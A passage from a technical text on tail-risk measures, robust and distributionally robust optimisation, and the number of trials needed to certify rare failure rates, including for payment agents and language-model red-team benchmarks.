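B is worse at each of these scales, but its score ranges from slightly above the average to nearly the maximum. The designer has to justify θ, which is harder to explain to a customer than "the worst 1%".

Entropic risk isn't coherent. At a scale of €100,000, doubling B's losses raises its score from €86 to €319, which is more than double and so violates homogeneity. It also violates subadditivity, because the doubled loss is the sum of two identical losses. Some designers will want a score that grows faster than the losses, because a loss twice as large can be more than twice as harmful. Diversifying can still lower entropic risk when total exposure is fixed, and the entropic risk of a sum of independent losses equals the sum of their individual entropic risks.

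The exponential bound on the chance constraint requires ρ_θ(L) + ln(1/α)/θ ≤ τ for some θ, where ρ_θ(L) is the entropic risk. For Student t outflows, CVaR is finite but entropic risk is infinite, so neither entropic risk nor the bound is useful.

### Losses with an infinite mean

CVaR also becomes infinite if the tail is heavy enough. When P(L > r) falls like r^(−k) and k is below 1, the average loss is infinite, and so is the average over any worst fraction of cases. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects estimates of k from many fields. It reports 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and nuclear accidents, and 0.65 for detected fraud in firms. In one study of banks' operational losses, six of eight business lines had an estimate below 1, and two of those were significantly below 1.

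A limit on CVaR rejects every decision with any exposure to such losses, so it cannot rank those decisions. VaR stays finite. If fraud losses start at €1,000 and follow an exact power law with k = 0.65, VaR at 1% is about €1.2 million.

Diversification can also increase risk when k is low enough. Chen and Wang describe a result for independent losses that follow the same Pareto distribution, the standard power law, with k at most 1. Spreading a fixed exposure over several such losses never lowers the chance of exceeding any given amount. At k = 0.65, splitting it in two raises the chance of a very large loss by about 27%; at k = 3, the same split cuts it by three-quarters. Ranking by VaR favors concentration, which is correct here even though it was a mistake in the loan example. This is a serious objection to Acerbi and Tasche's view that no sensible axioms could permit violations of subadditivity.

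No company can lose more than all the money in the world, so the designer can justify capping the loss, which makes CVaR finite but dependent on the cap. In the fraud example, CVaR at 1% is about €5 million with a cap of €10 million, €14 million with a cap of €100 million and €34 million with a cap of €1 billion. Chen and Wang warn that such corrections "may give varying or even misleading results". Capping also doesn't restore the case for diversification at every level. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) proves that, at a fixed VaR level, concentration remains better if the caps are high enough.

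A cap on losses is legitimate when a contract or bankruptcy actually limits what the company can lose. The capped figure then covers only the company's losses, and customers and creditors bear the rest.

Chen and Wang mention another option, range value at risk, which averages the quantiles between two rates. In the fraud example, it is about €6 million between 0.1% and 1%. A designer who uses it assumes that the worst 0.1% of cases can be ignored.

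### Losses with no agreed number

CVaR requires a loss scale on which ratios are meaningful, whereas a chance constraint only requires sorting outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable. At α = 1%, policy B has a higher CVaR than A only if its rare loss is more than 20 times as bad as A's common one. In euros it is 100 times as bad, so B has the higher CVaR. On the severity scale of Rabanser and colleagues it is only four times as bad (1.0 against 0.25), so CVaR is 0.05 for B and 0.25 for A, which makes A the riskier policy again.

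Financial losses can be compared in euros. If B's rare failure were a death and A's common failure a minor injury, there would be no such figures to compare. The designer could compute CVaR for a range of weights on death relative to injury, and act on a ranking of A and B only if it holds across the whole range. This assumes that the people affected agree on the range.

Alternatively, the designer can treat the number of deaths as a separate loss with its own CVaR limit. This avoids stating an exchange rate between lives and money, although the cost of tightening the limit still implies one. It also assumes that deaths add up, so that within the worst cases one accident that kills 100 people counts the same as 100 accidents that kill one each. Counting deaths also doesn't guarantee a usable average. Chen and Wang cite estimates of k below 1 for casualties in major earthquakes and pandemics,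 where the only certain cap is the size of the population.

### Estimates from a handful of observations

*Optimizing tail risks using an importance sampling based extrapolation for heavy-tailed objectives* (2020) notes that the usual estimate of CVaR from n observations is the average of the αn largest. With 1,000 payments and α = 1%, that is the average of the ten largest payments.

Under policy B, a sample of 1,000 payments has a 61% chance of containing no large loss, which makes the estimate zero, and a 30% chance of containing exactly one, which makes it €10,000. A sample of this size can never give the true value of €5,000. The standard error is still about €2,200 with 10,000 payments and falls to about €220 with a million.

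Choosing between agents by their estimated CVaR makes this worse. If a company tests ten agents, all as bad as B, on 1,000 separate payments each and picks the one with the lowest estimate, that estimate will almost certainly be zero.

Extreme-value theory offers a way to use more of the data. *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019) relies on a theorem of Pickands, Balkema and de Haan. For a broad class of distributions, the excess of a loss over a high threshold u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

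P(L − u > z | L > u) ≈ (1 + ξz/s)^(−1/ξ),

where s is a scale and ξ = 1/k for a power-law tail. The analyst fits ξ and s to all the observations above u, then extrapolates. If a share p of losses exceeds u and α is smaller than p,

VaR_α = u + (s/ξ)((p/α)^ξ − 1) and CVaR_α = (VaR_α + s − ξu)/(1 − ξ).

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 losses exceed €10,000, and the fit gives s = €5,000 and ξ = 0.5. CVaR at 0.1% is then about €141,000, whereas the plain estimate would use only the single largest loss. But with 50 observations, the estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.2. If s is held fixed, CVaR is about €70,000 at ξ = 0.3 and about €371,000 at ξ = 0.7.

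The method assumes that u is high enough for the approximation to hold and that the same smooth tail continues beyond the data. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) also assumes ξ < 1, which means the mean is finite. Analysts can check that assumption with the Hill estimator, which computes k from the logarithms of the largest observations. For the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, Chen and Wang show an estimate of k of about 0.85, which is too low for a finite mean, so the CVaR formula doesn't apply there. They add that the estimator can be inaccurate when the tail is not close to a pure power law or when observations depend on one another.

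Policy B violates the smoothness assumption because its losses are either zero or €100,000. A sample without a large loss has no excesses to fit a curve to.

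## Robust optimisation and limits that hold for every case in a set

When the records contain no large loss, a designer has no tail to fit but may still know the range in which the unknown quantities lie. *Robust optimisation* needs only that range. The designer chooses an *uncertainty set* Z and requires

L(x, ζ) ≤ τ for every ζ in Z,

where ζ stands for the unknown quantities. This is a *robust constraint*. It involves no probabilities, so it has neither a tolerated rate nor a certificate error. If a bank blocks every payment above €500, for instance, the payment agent cannot lose more than €500 on one payment, whatever invoice it receives.

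Robust optimisation follows the statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which is to choose the decision whose worst outcome is the least bad. The rule has been a standard part of decision theory since the 1950s. The heating oil work that led to chance constraints also began with this approach, and Soyster applied it to linear programs in 1973. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the subject was then neglected until the late 1990s, when Kouvelis and Yu, El Ghaoui and his co-authors, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski took it up again.

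The main obstacle is computational, because a box or a ball contains infinitely many points and a robust constraint therefore amounts to infinitely many ordinary ones. For simple sets, the designer can find the worst point algebraically and write the constraint for that point alone. The resulting problem is called the *robust counterpart*.

### The worst point of a box and of an ellipsoid

Suppose that the loss is linear in the disturbances:

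L = m + d₁ζ₁ + … + dₙζₙ.

Here m is the forecast loss and dᵢ is the effect of disturbance i. Both may depend linearly on the decision x.

In a *box*, each ζᵢ lies between −1 and 1. The loss is largest when every ζᵢ is at full size and has the same sign as dᵢ, so the robust counterpart is

m + |d₁| + … + |dₙ| ≤ τ.

An *ellipsoid* limits the disturbances jointly, by ζ₁² + … + ζₙ² ≤ Ω². (In these rescaled units it is a ball of radius Ω.) By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the dᵢζᵢ is at most Ω times √(d₁² + … + dₙ²), and it reaches that value when the disturbances are proportional to the d's. The robust counterpart is

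m + Ω √(d₁² + … + dₙ²) ≤ τ.

In the earlier example of 100 payments that each deviate from forecast by up to €1,000, the box requires a reserve of €100,000 above the forecast, and the ellipsoid requires €10,000 × Ω, or €30,000 for Ω = 3. Only the box includes the case in which all 100 payments exceed their forecasts by the full €1,000. In that case the squared deviations, in units of €1,000, sum to 100, which is above the ellipsoid's limit of Ω² = 9.

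The choice of set can change the decision completely. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* considers 150 shares whose expected returns rise from 15% to 20% a year, with the riskier shares offering more. Putting everything into the share with the highest expected return loses 9% half the time. With the box as the uncertainty set, the best plan is to hold only the safest share, which guarantees about 12.7% and returns 15% on average. An ellipsoid with Ω = 1.5 leads to equal holdings of all 150 shares, with an average return of about 17.5%. In 3,600 simulated years, this portfolio always earned at least 11%. Its average return is therefore higher than the box portfolio's, but its worst years can fall below the 12.7% that the box guarantees.

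### From an ellipsoid to a violation probability

The size Ω looks arbitrary until one attaches probabilities to the disturbances. Suppose that they are independent, lie between −1 and 1 and have mean zero. Write S for the sum of the dᵢζᵢ and D for √(d₁² + … + dₙ²). The exponential method used above for chance constraints then bounds the probability that S exceeds ΩD. By Hoeffding's lemma, the average of e^(sζ) is at most e^(s²/2) for each disturbance, so independence gives E[e^(sS)] ≤ e^(s²D²/2). For every positive s, P(S > ΩD) is therefore at most e^(s²D²/2 − sΩD). The best choice is s = Ω/D, which gives

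P(S > ΩD) ≤ exp(−Ω²/2).

To keep the violation probability at or below α, the designer sets Ω = √(2 ln(1/α)). Ω is about 3.0 for α = 1% and 5.3 for one in a million, so the 100 payments need reserves of €30,300 and €52,600. The simplified Bernstein bound also gave €52,600, and this match reflects a general result. Nemirovski shows in *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization* that for a constraint linear in the random quantities, every approximation built from a generating function, including the CVaR condition, is the robust counterpart for some convex set.

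The ellipsoid need not contain any of the possible outcomes. If every payment is off by exactly €1,000 in either direction, the squares of the deviations, in units of €1,000, always sum to 100, so an ellipsoid with Ω² = 27.6 contains none of the possible cases. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show that the same can happen in their portfolio example with Ω = 6 and more than 36 shares, yet the portfolio falls short of its promised return with probability below 10⁻⁷. The constraint holds for nearly all outcomes outside the set because the total is large only when most deviations are in the same direction.

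With few disturbances, an ellipsoid can be more conservative than the box. For 25 payments, Ω = 5.26 requires €26,300, although the total error in the payments cannot exceed €25,000. Intersecting the two sets removes the excess and preserves the probability bound.

Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet (2021), in *Probabilistic Guarantees in Robust Optimization*, extend the bound to convex sets of any shape. For independent disturbances it becomes exp(−R²/2), where R is the radius of the largest ball around the forecast that fits inside the set. If the n disturbances are not independent, the bound weakens to exp(−R²/(2n)). For the 100 payments and R = 5.26, this only limits the chance of a shortfall to 87%. When one shared cause moved all 100 payments together, a reserve of this size did fall short half the time.

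### A budget of uncertainty

An ellipsoid adds square roots to a linear program, which makes it somewhat harder to solve. Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, proposed a set that keeps the problem linear. Each disturbance stays between −1 and 1, and the absolute values sum to at most Γ, the *budget of uncertainty*. If Γ is a whole number, the worst case has the Γ most damaging disturbances at full size and the rest at zero, so the reserve is the sum of the Γ largest d's.

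For independent disturbances with mean zero, the violation probability is at most exp(−Γ²/(2n)), so Γ has to be √n times the ellipsoid's Ω to give the same guarantee. With 100 payments and α = 1%, Γ is 30.3, so the company plans for about 30 payments going wrong in full.

When all payments are the same size, the budget and the ellipsoid require the same reserve. If 10 payments can each deviate by €5,500 and the other 90 by €500, the total possible deviation is still €100,000, but the reserves differ. At α = 1% the ellipsoid requires about €54,700 and the budget about €65,200, because the budget allows all ten large payments to deviate by the full €5,500 at once.

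Once the reserve is known, an auditor can tighten the bound by dividing the reserve by D and using the result in place of Ω, as Bertsimas and colleagues do. For the €65,200 reserve, the result is 3.6 and the violation probability is at most 0.15%, well below the 1% the designer asked for. For the €100,000 reserve on 100 equal payments, the result is 10 and the bound is about 2 × 10⁻²², so the box is far more cautious than necessary if the payments are independent.

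Bertsimas and Sim measured the *price of robustness*, meaning the value given up for protection, on a knapsack problem. The task was to choose from 200 items to maximise total value under a weight limit, when each item's weight could be off by 10%. With Γ at about 37, total value fell by 1.54% and the probability of exceeding the limit was at most 0.57%, by a tighter bound than the exponential one. Protecting against all 200 errors at once reduced total value by about 5.5%.

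### Limits that hold for every distribution in a set

These probability bounds already cover more than one distribution, since they hold for any independent disturbances with the right range and mean. *Distributionally robust optimisation* makes this explicit. The designer specifies an *ambiguity set* 𝒫 of distributions and requires

P(L > τ) ≤ α for every P in 𝒫.

If 𝒫 contains a single distribution, this is an ordinary chance constraint. If 𝒫 contains every distribution on Z, this is a robust constraint for any α below 1, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on the worst point.

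Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Scarf's is a *moment set*, which contains all distributions with given averages, variances or similar quantities. For a loss with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality states that

P(L ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 1/(1 + k²),

and some distribution attains the bound. The company's cash buffer must therefore be μ + σ√((1 − α)/α). With the same mean and standard deviation as before, that is €299,000 for α = 1% and €20.1 million for one in a million.

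The worst distribution at α = 1% puts 1% of its probability at €299,000 and the rest at about €98,000, which is unlike any real company's outflows. Kuhn and colleagues argue more generally that moment sets always include implausible distributions that ample data could rule out, because very different distributions can share the same moments. This criticism led to sets that contain only distributions close to a reference, usually the distribution of the recorded data. These sets differ in how they measure closeness.

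### Kullback–Leibler divergence and rare failures

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of a distribution Q from a nominal distribution P is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(i) ln(Q(i)/P(i)).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and with natural logarithms its unit is the *nat*. A divergence of only 0.01 nats is enough to turn a fair coin into one that lands heads 57% of the time.

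Let p be the failure rate under P. To raise the rate to q at the smallest divergence, Q multiplies the probability of every failing case by q/p and that of every other case by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The divergence is then

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

and the highest failure rate in the set is the q for which this equals the permitted radius. For p = one in a million and a radius of 0.01, q is about 0.00157. The first term is then 0.0116 and the second is −0.0016, which add up to 0.01. The failure rate has risen nearly 1,600 times.

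| Nominal failure rate | Highest rate within 0.01 nats | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (policy A) | 8.4% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 2.7% | 2.7 |
| 0.05% (policy B) | 0.62% | 12 |
| One in a million | 0.157% | about 1,570 |

The divergence weights each logarithm by the probability under Q, so multiplying a rare event's probability many times over adds little to it. A shift too small to notice can therefore invalidate a guarantee about the far tail while barely affecting one about common failures. Even at the raised rate of 0.157%, an auditor would have to check about 1,900 payments for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The two payment policies have the same average loss of €50, but a shift within 0.01 nats can raise A's to €84 and B's to about €620.

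A chance constraint over a KL set is an ordinary chance constraint with a stricter limit on the failure rate. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% throughout the set, the designer needs a nominal rate of about 0.16%. To guarantee at most one in a million, the nominal rate would have to be about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁹, which nobody can check against evidence.

KL sets also underlie the exponential bound on chance constraints. The highest average loss over all distributions within KL divergence r of the nominal one equals the smallest value, over θ, of the entropic risk plus r/θ. The exponential bound has this form with r = ln(1/α), so at α = 1% it limits the average loss under every distribution within 4.6 nats of the nominal one.

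A KL set centred on a data sample has a serious gap, because every distribution at a finite divergence from the sample gives zero probability to outcomes the sample doesn't contain. If 1,000 recorded payments under policy B include no large loss, every distribution in the set has a failure rate of zero, however large the radius.

### Wasserstein distance and moved probability

The *Wasserstein distance* accounts for how far apart outcomes are. If we picture the probability of each outcome as a pile of sand, the distance between two distributions is the least average distance the sand must travel to turn one arrangement into the other. The set of all distributions within radius r of the recorded data therefore includes some that give probability to outcomes nobody has recorded.

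Suppose that there are N recorded cases, each with probability 1/N. For a decision x, let hᵢ(x) be the distance from case i to the nearest point at which the loss exceeds τ, or zero if case i already exceeds it. The worst distribution in the set spends its travel allowance r on the cases that are closest to failure. It cannot raise the failure rate above α if moving the closest αN cases costs at least r. Taking αN as a whole number, the chance constraint becomes a condition on the data:

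the average of the αN smallest hᵢ(x) is at least r/α.

When the loss is a weighted sum aᵢᵀx, with the coefficients aᵢ taken from case i, the distance to failure is (τ − aᵢᵀx)/‖x‖, or zero if that is negative. The zeros make the exact problem one with whole-number variables, since the solver must decide which recorded cases to let fail. Ignoring them gives a stricter but convex condition:

CVaR_α(L(x)) + (r/α) ‖x‖ ≤ τ.

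The first term is the tail average of the recorded losses. The second term is a margin for unrecorded losses, with a square root similar to the ellipsoid's.

For the cash buffer, the condition is that the buffer is at least CVaR plus r/α. Take r = €200, which is 1% of the standard deviation. At α = 1% the margin is €20,000. At one in a million it is €200 million, because the allowance suffices to move one millionth of the probability that far. Here is what each set requires, in thousands of euros, when the reference is the normal distribution:

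| Distributions the buffer must cover | α = 1% | α = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| The normal distribution alone | 147 | 195 |
| All within 0.01 nats of it | 159 | about 2,930 |
| All within a Wasserstein distance of €200 | 173 | about 200,200 |
| All with the same mean and standard deviation | 299 | 20,100 |

At 1%, protecting against small errors in the distribution requires 8% or 18% more cash. At one in a million, the size of the buffer depends almost entirely on which distributions the set includes. If a company's outflows cannot physically exceed some amount, it can exclude every distribution that allows larger outflows, and the buffer then never needs to exceed that amount.

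### Who chooses the set

A robust constraint covers the worst case only within a set that someone chose. In *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2006) list as an assumption of the method that the designer is responsible for the consequences when, and only when, the data lie within that set. In the share example, they write that "we are not obliged to include into the uncertainty set all which may happen", and they call the ellipsoid's size a subjective value that reflects the investor's attitude to risk. An engineer can often take a range from a component's data sheet, but nobody has a comparable range for the texts that reach a language model.

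One response is to limit the damage outside the set as well. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski describe a *globalised* robust counterpart, in which Z is only the normal range of the data. The constraint must hold whenever the data are in Z. If they fall outside it, the violation may be at most a fixed multiple of their distance from Z. With a multiple of 0.5, outflows that exceed their normal range by €10,000 may leave the company at most €5,000 short. Unlike a chance constraint, this limits the size of a violation. But the designer still has to choose the normal range and the multiple, and find a decision that meets the limit, such as buying insurance that covers half of any excess.

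Critics also say robust optimisation is too cautious. Kuhn and colleagues attribute this to the way it treats all points in the set equally and considers only the worst of them. In practice, the loss in performance is sometimes negligible. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, computed robust solutions for 90 problems from NETLIB, a public test collection, and found that these solutions "nearly lose nothing in optimality".

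Much of the caution in robust optimisation comes from fixing every decision in advance. Suppose a company has two accounts that will together need €100,000, but nobody knows how much each will need. If the company must fix both balances in advance, it has to hold €100,000 in each account, or €200,000 in total, but it needs only half that if it can transfer money between them later. An *adjustable* robust counterpart lets later decisions depend on what has happened by then. The best rule for making those decisions is usually too hard to compute, so designers consider only *affine* rules, such as ordering a fixed quantity plus a weighted sum of past demands.

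Nemirovski reports a test on 768 inventory problems with ten periods and demand uncertain by 10–50%. The affine rules achieved the same worst-case cost as the best possible rules in every problem. Plans fixed in advance matched that cost in 38% of the problems. In a quarter of the problems, fixed plans cost more than twice as much, sometimes hundreds of times as much, and in another 15% no fixed plan satisfied the constraints. When the aim is to minimise average cost instead, the affine rules no longer match the best possible rules in every problem.

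The most direct way to address both objections is to build the set from data. Bertsimas and colleagues review methods that use statistical tests to construct an uncertainty set with a stated violation probability. These methods calibrate the set for one constraint, and the guarantee applies only to that constraint. A set that contains the true outcome with probability 1 − α works for any constraint, but it can be prohibitively large.

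For ambiguity sets, the designer can choose the radius so that the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. Any limit that holds throughout the set then holds for the true distribution, with certificate error δ. This is a *finite-sample guarantee* because it applies to the data at hand, without requiring the sample to grow indefinitely. As data accumulate, the radius can shrink towards zero, and the problem approaches one in which the distribution is known.

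The radius shrinks slowly, however. With losses that depend on d quantities, the standard Wasserstein guarantee needs a radius proportional to N^(−1/d) when d is above 2. Halving the radius with ten quantities takes about 1,000 times as much data. Even with one quantity, bounding a small tail probability takes a lot of data. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the true probability of exceeding any buffer to the share of recorded days that exceeded it plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), for all buffers at once, with certificate error δ. With 1,000 recorded days and δ = 1%, this adds 4.8 percentage points. With this bound, the company could not certify α = 1% with fewer than about 23,000 days of records, or 63 years, even if no recorded day exceeded the buffer.

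A radius computed this way covers only sampling error and assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the records. A designer who expects fraudsters to change their methods has to enlarge the set by judgement. At a tolerated rate of one in a million, even an extra 0.01 nats is too much.

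## How many trials a small failure probability needs

The company needed 23,000 days of records because its bound covered every possible buffer at once. If it fixes one buffer before looking at the records, 459 days without a shortfall are enough to certify α = 1% with the same 1% certificate error.

### A fixed system and a clean record

Suppose that a system fails with unknown probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. It passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have probability exactly δ:

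(1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n.

For δ = 5%, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, which gives the *rule of three*: after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. The numerator rises to 4.6 for δ = 1% and 6.9 for δ = 0.1%. The auditor who found 100 clean payments could have certified a failure rate below 3%, but not one below 0.01%.

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. At 10,000 payments a day, that is 300 days. A shorter test isn't enough, because a system that fails slightly more often than one in a million would pass it more than 5% of the time. Testers can use fewer trials only if they record more than pass or fail, or if they make failures more common in the test and correct the estimate for it.

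The system's true failure rate also has to be well below α for it to be likely to pass. If the true rate is a third of α, the system has only a 37% chance of completing 3/α trials without a failure. At a tenth of α, the chance is 74%.

When some trials fail, the *Clopper–Pearson* bound replaces the rule of three. After x failures in n trials, it is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summing over i = 0, …, x,

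where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials from n. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing x failures or fewer. The bound falls below the true rate only if the count is so low that it, or anything lower, had a probability under δ, and such counts together have probability at most δ. For small rates and δ = 5%, the bound is about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 10.5/n after five. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself. The usual normal approximation gives a margin of error of zero when there are no failures.

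*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-sided version to a language model's answers to one fixed prompt. This version splits δ between an upper and a lower bound, so the numerator at 95% confidence is 3.7 when no failures are seen. The model gave no harmful answers in the test at a temperature of 0.7, and the lower bound stayed at zero. At 1.0 it gave four, and the bounds jumped as these appeared.

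*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares these requirements with the sizes of public safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight it covers has 2,100. The middle columns give the probability that a model with the stated failure rate produces no failures.

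| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 100,000 trials | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | under 0.1% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

A run on AdvBench with no harmful outputs bounds the failure rate at 0.57%, or one in 174. Kaur argues that this is useful evidence about common failures but nearly worthless for rare catastrophic ones, and that developers should publish the bound instead of reporting that they observed no harmful outputs.

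### Decisions optimised on the sample

Companies usually choose a buffer to fit their records, which makes it look safer than it is. The *scenario approach*, which Calafiore and Campi introduced in 2005 and 2006, accounts for this. The designer samples N conditions ζ₁, …, ζ_N at random and enforces all of them:

minimise c(x) subject to L(x, ζᵢ) ≤ τ for i = 1, …, N.

The solution x\* fails on new conditions with probability V(x\*). This probability depends on the sample, so a bound on it needs both a tolerated rate α and a certificate error δ.

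For the cash buffer, the solution is the largest outflow on record. Let q be the amount that outflows exceed with probability α. The buffer is too small only if all N recorded outflows were below q, which has probability (1 − α)ᴺ. The formula is the same for a fixed system with no failures, so 459 days are enough here too.

With more variables, the designer needs more samples. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved in 2008 that if the problem is convex in d variables,

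P(V(x\*) > α) ≤ Σ C(N, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summing over i = 0, …, d − 1.

The right-hand side is the probability of fewer than d failures in N trials at rate α. This is the Clopper–Pearson formula with d − 1 failures, so each variable after the first adds as many required samples as one observed failure of a fixed system. The bound holds for any distribution of conditions, so the designer doesn't need to know the distribution.

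The proof relies on *support constraints*, the sampled conditions whose removal would change the solution. A convex problem in d variables has at most d of them, however large the sample. If we add a new condition to the N sampled ones, the old solution can violate it only if the new condition is a support constraint of the enlarged problem. All N + 1 conditions are random draws from the same distribution, so the probability that the new one is a support constraint is at most d/(N + 1), which bounds the average violation probability.

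To get the whole distribution, Campi and Garatti start with problems that always have exactly d support constraints. Each set of d samples is equally likely to determine the solution. If the solution for those d samples has violation probability v, it satisfies the constraints from the other N − d samples with probability (1 − v)ᴺ⁻ᵈ. The probabilities of all the possible sets must add up to 1 for every N, which happens only if P(v ≤ t) = tᵈ. Integrating over this distribution gives the binomial sum exactly. The guarantee is at least as strong for problems with fewer support constraints.

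Their example takes 1,650 points from an unknown distribution in the plane and finds the strip of least vertical height that contains them all. The strip has three variables: its slope, its position and its half-width. The probability that it misses more than 1% of the distribution is

0.99¹⁶⁵⁰ × (1 + 16.7 + 138.8) = 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ × 156.5, or about 10⁻⁵.

On average the strip misses 3/1,651 of the distribution, or 0.18%. The 1% figure is larger because it holds with near certainty. An earlier bound by Calafiore and Campi on the probability of missing more than 1% gives 48.4, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

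For ten variables and a certificate error of 10⁻⁵, the theorem requires 285 samples at α = 10%, 2,942 at 1% and 29,513 at 0.1%. The number grows in proportion to 1/α, so one in a million would take about 30 million. Grammatico, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *A scenario approach for non-convex control design*, give a simpler formula that is always sufficient:

N ≥ (1.58/α) × (d − 1 + ln(1/δ)).

The required number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so high confidence needs relatively few extra samples. In the ten-variable case, reducing δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ adds about 18/α samples, which less than doubles the total. Adding variables has a larger effect. For 200 variables with α and δ both at 1%, Nemirovski and Shapiro calculated in 2006 that the bound then available required 285,063 samples, which they considered a serious obstacle even for medium-sized problems. The simpler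 formula requires about 32,200 and the binomial sum about 23,400, but all three grow linearly with the number of variables.

### Networks with billions of weights

A neural network's variables are its weights. If the theorem applied to a network with a billion weights, certifying α = 1% would take more than 100 billion samples. With fewer samples than weights, the bound would be 1.

The theorem does not apply anyway, because the training problem is not convex in the weights, so the number of support constraints can exceed d. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, show a small problem in which removing any one of six constraints changes the solution. Grammatico and colleagues construct one where the number of support constraints has no upper limit, even though only the cost is non-convex. Older results from statistical learning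 theory cover non-convex problems, but they replace d with the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the possible patterns of failure are. With a VC dimension of 10, α = 0.1% and δ = 10⁻⁵, they require about 425,000 samples, and the VC dimension may be infinite.

If the company sets aside test cases that play no part in training, the finished network is a fixed system when it is tested, and the rule of three applies however many weights it has. The later scenario theory is for designers who want to use the same data to train the network and to certify it.

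Campi, Garatti and Ramponi wait until the solution is known and then count k, the size of a subset of the samples that would have produced the same solution. If the solution satisfies all N samples, its violation probability is at most

1 − (δ / (N × C(N, k)))^(1/(N − k)),

with certificate error δ. For N = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this is 5.4% if k = 6 and 7.7% if k = 11. The number of variables does not appear. But the designer can no longer work out in advance how many samples will be enough. Finding a small subset can also be slow, because the standard method leaves out one sample at a time and solves the problem again.

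*Pick-to-Learn* avoids that search by building the subset during training. According to *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024), the algorithm tests an initial model on all the data, moves the case with the largest loss into a separate set and trains the model on that set. It repeats this with the remaining cases until the model makes no errors on them, and k is the number of cases in the set. *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025) notes that deep networks had no such scheme until recently.

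*Compression, Generalization and Learning* (2023) gives a sharper bound that applies here. Its condition is that the method would pick the same subset if any of the unpicked cases were left out. The bound lowers 5.4% to 3.1% and 7.7% to 4.0% in the examples above. Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026) proved in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* that no better bound is possible under that condition alone.

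In *Learning by Compression*, Garatti and Campi (2026) allow the finished model to fail on some of its own data and add those cases to k. The failure rate is then at most k/N plus a margin that shrinks like 1/√N. They also prove that no valid bound with confidence above 50% can be lower than k/N, so a network that depends on 1,000 of its training cases would need at least a billion cases to certify a failure rate of one in a million.

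### What the trials have to be like

All these bounds assume that the trials are independent draws from the conditions of use. Bounds for a fixed system also assume that the system does not change during the trials, that the judge labels every outcome correctly, and that nobody has used the test cases to improve the system.

Test prompts are often not independent, because testers generate many of them from a few templates. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent ones, and a run with no failures would bound the failure rate at roughly 2% instead of 0.57%. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly.

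Testers must also decide what counts as one trial. Anthropic sampled five responses from Claude 2 to each of 328 test prompts and reported that four prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that these figures put the share of prompts that can produce such a response between 0.33% and 3.09%, but don't bound the share of responses that are worse than a refusal, which is the rate users experience. Similarly, an expert who sends a model 100 messages, each adapted to the previous answer, has run one trial.

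Repeating the same inputs does not help either. If policy B always fails on certain invoices and never on the others, an auditor who runs it 3,000 times on each of 1,000 invoices gets three million results, but has the same 61% chance of seeing no failure as one who runs it once on each.

The requirement that the system stay fixed is hard to meet over 300 days. If the supplier updates the model on day 200, the two million trials before the update come from a system the company no longer uses.

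### Repairing the system and testing it again

Developers who find failures in a test normally fix them and rerun it. Suppose the payment agent fails on 1% of invoices, each time for a reason specific to that invoice. A team tests it on 3,000 invoices, finds about 30 failures and writes a special rule for each. All 3,000 now pass, so by the rule of three the failure rate seems to be at most 0.1%. The agent still fails on 1% of new invoices, ten times that bound. The bound should be wrong at most 5% of the time, but with this procedure it is wrong almost every time.

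Repairs that also prevent failures outside the test cases reduce the error without removing it. If 24 of the 30 failures had one shared cause and the team eliminated it, the true failure rate would fall to 0.2%, still twice the certified rate.

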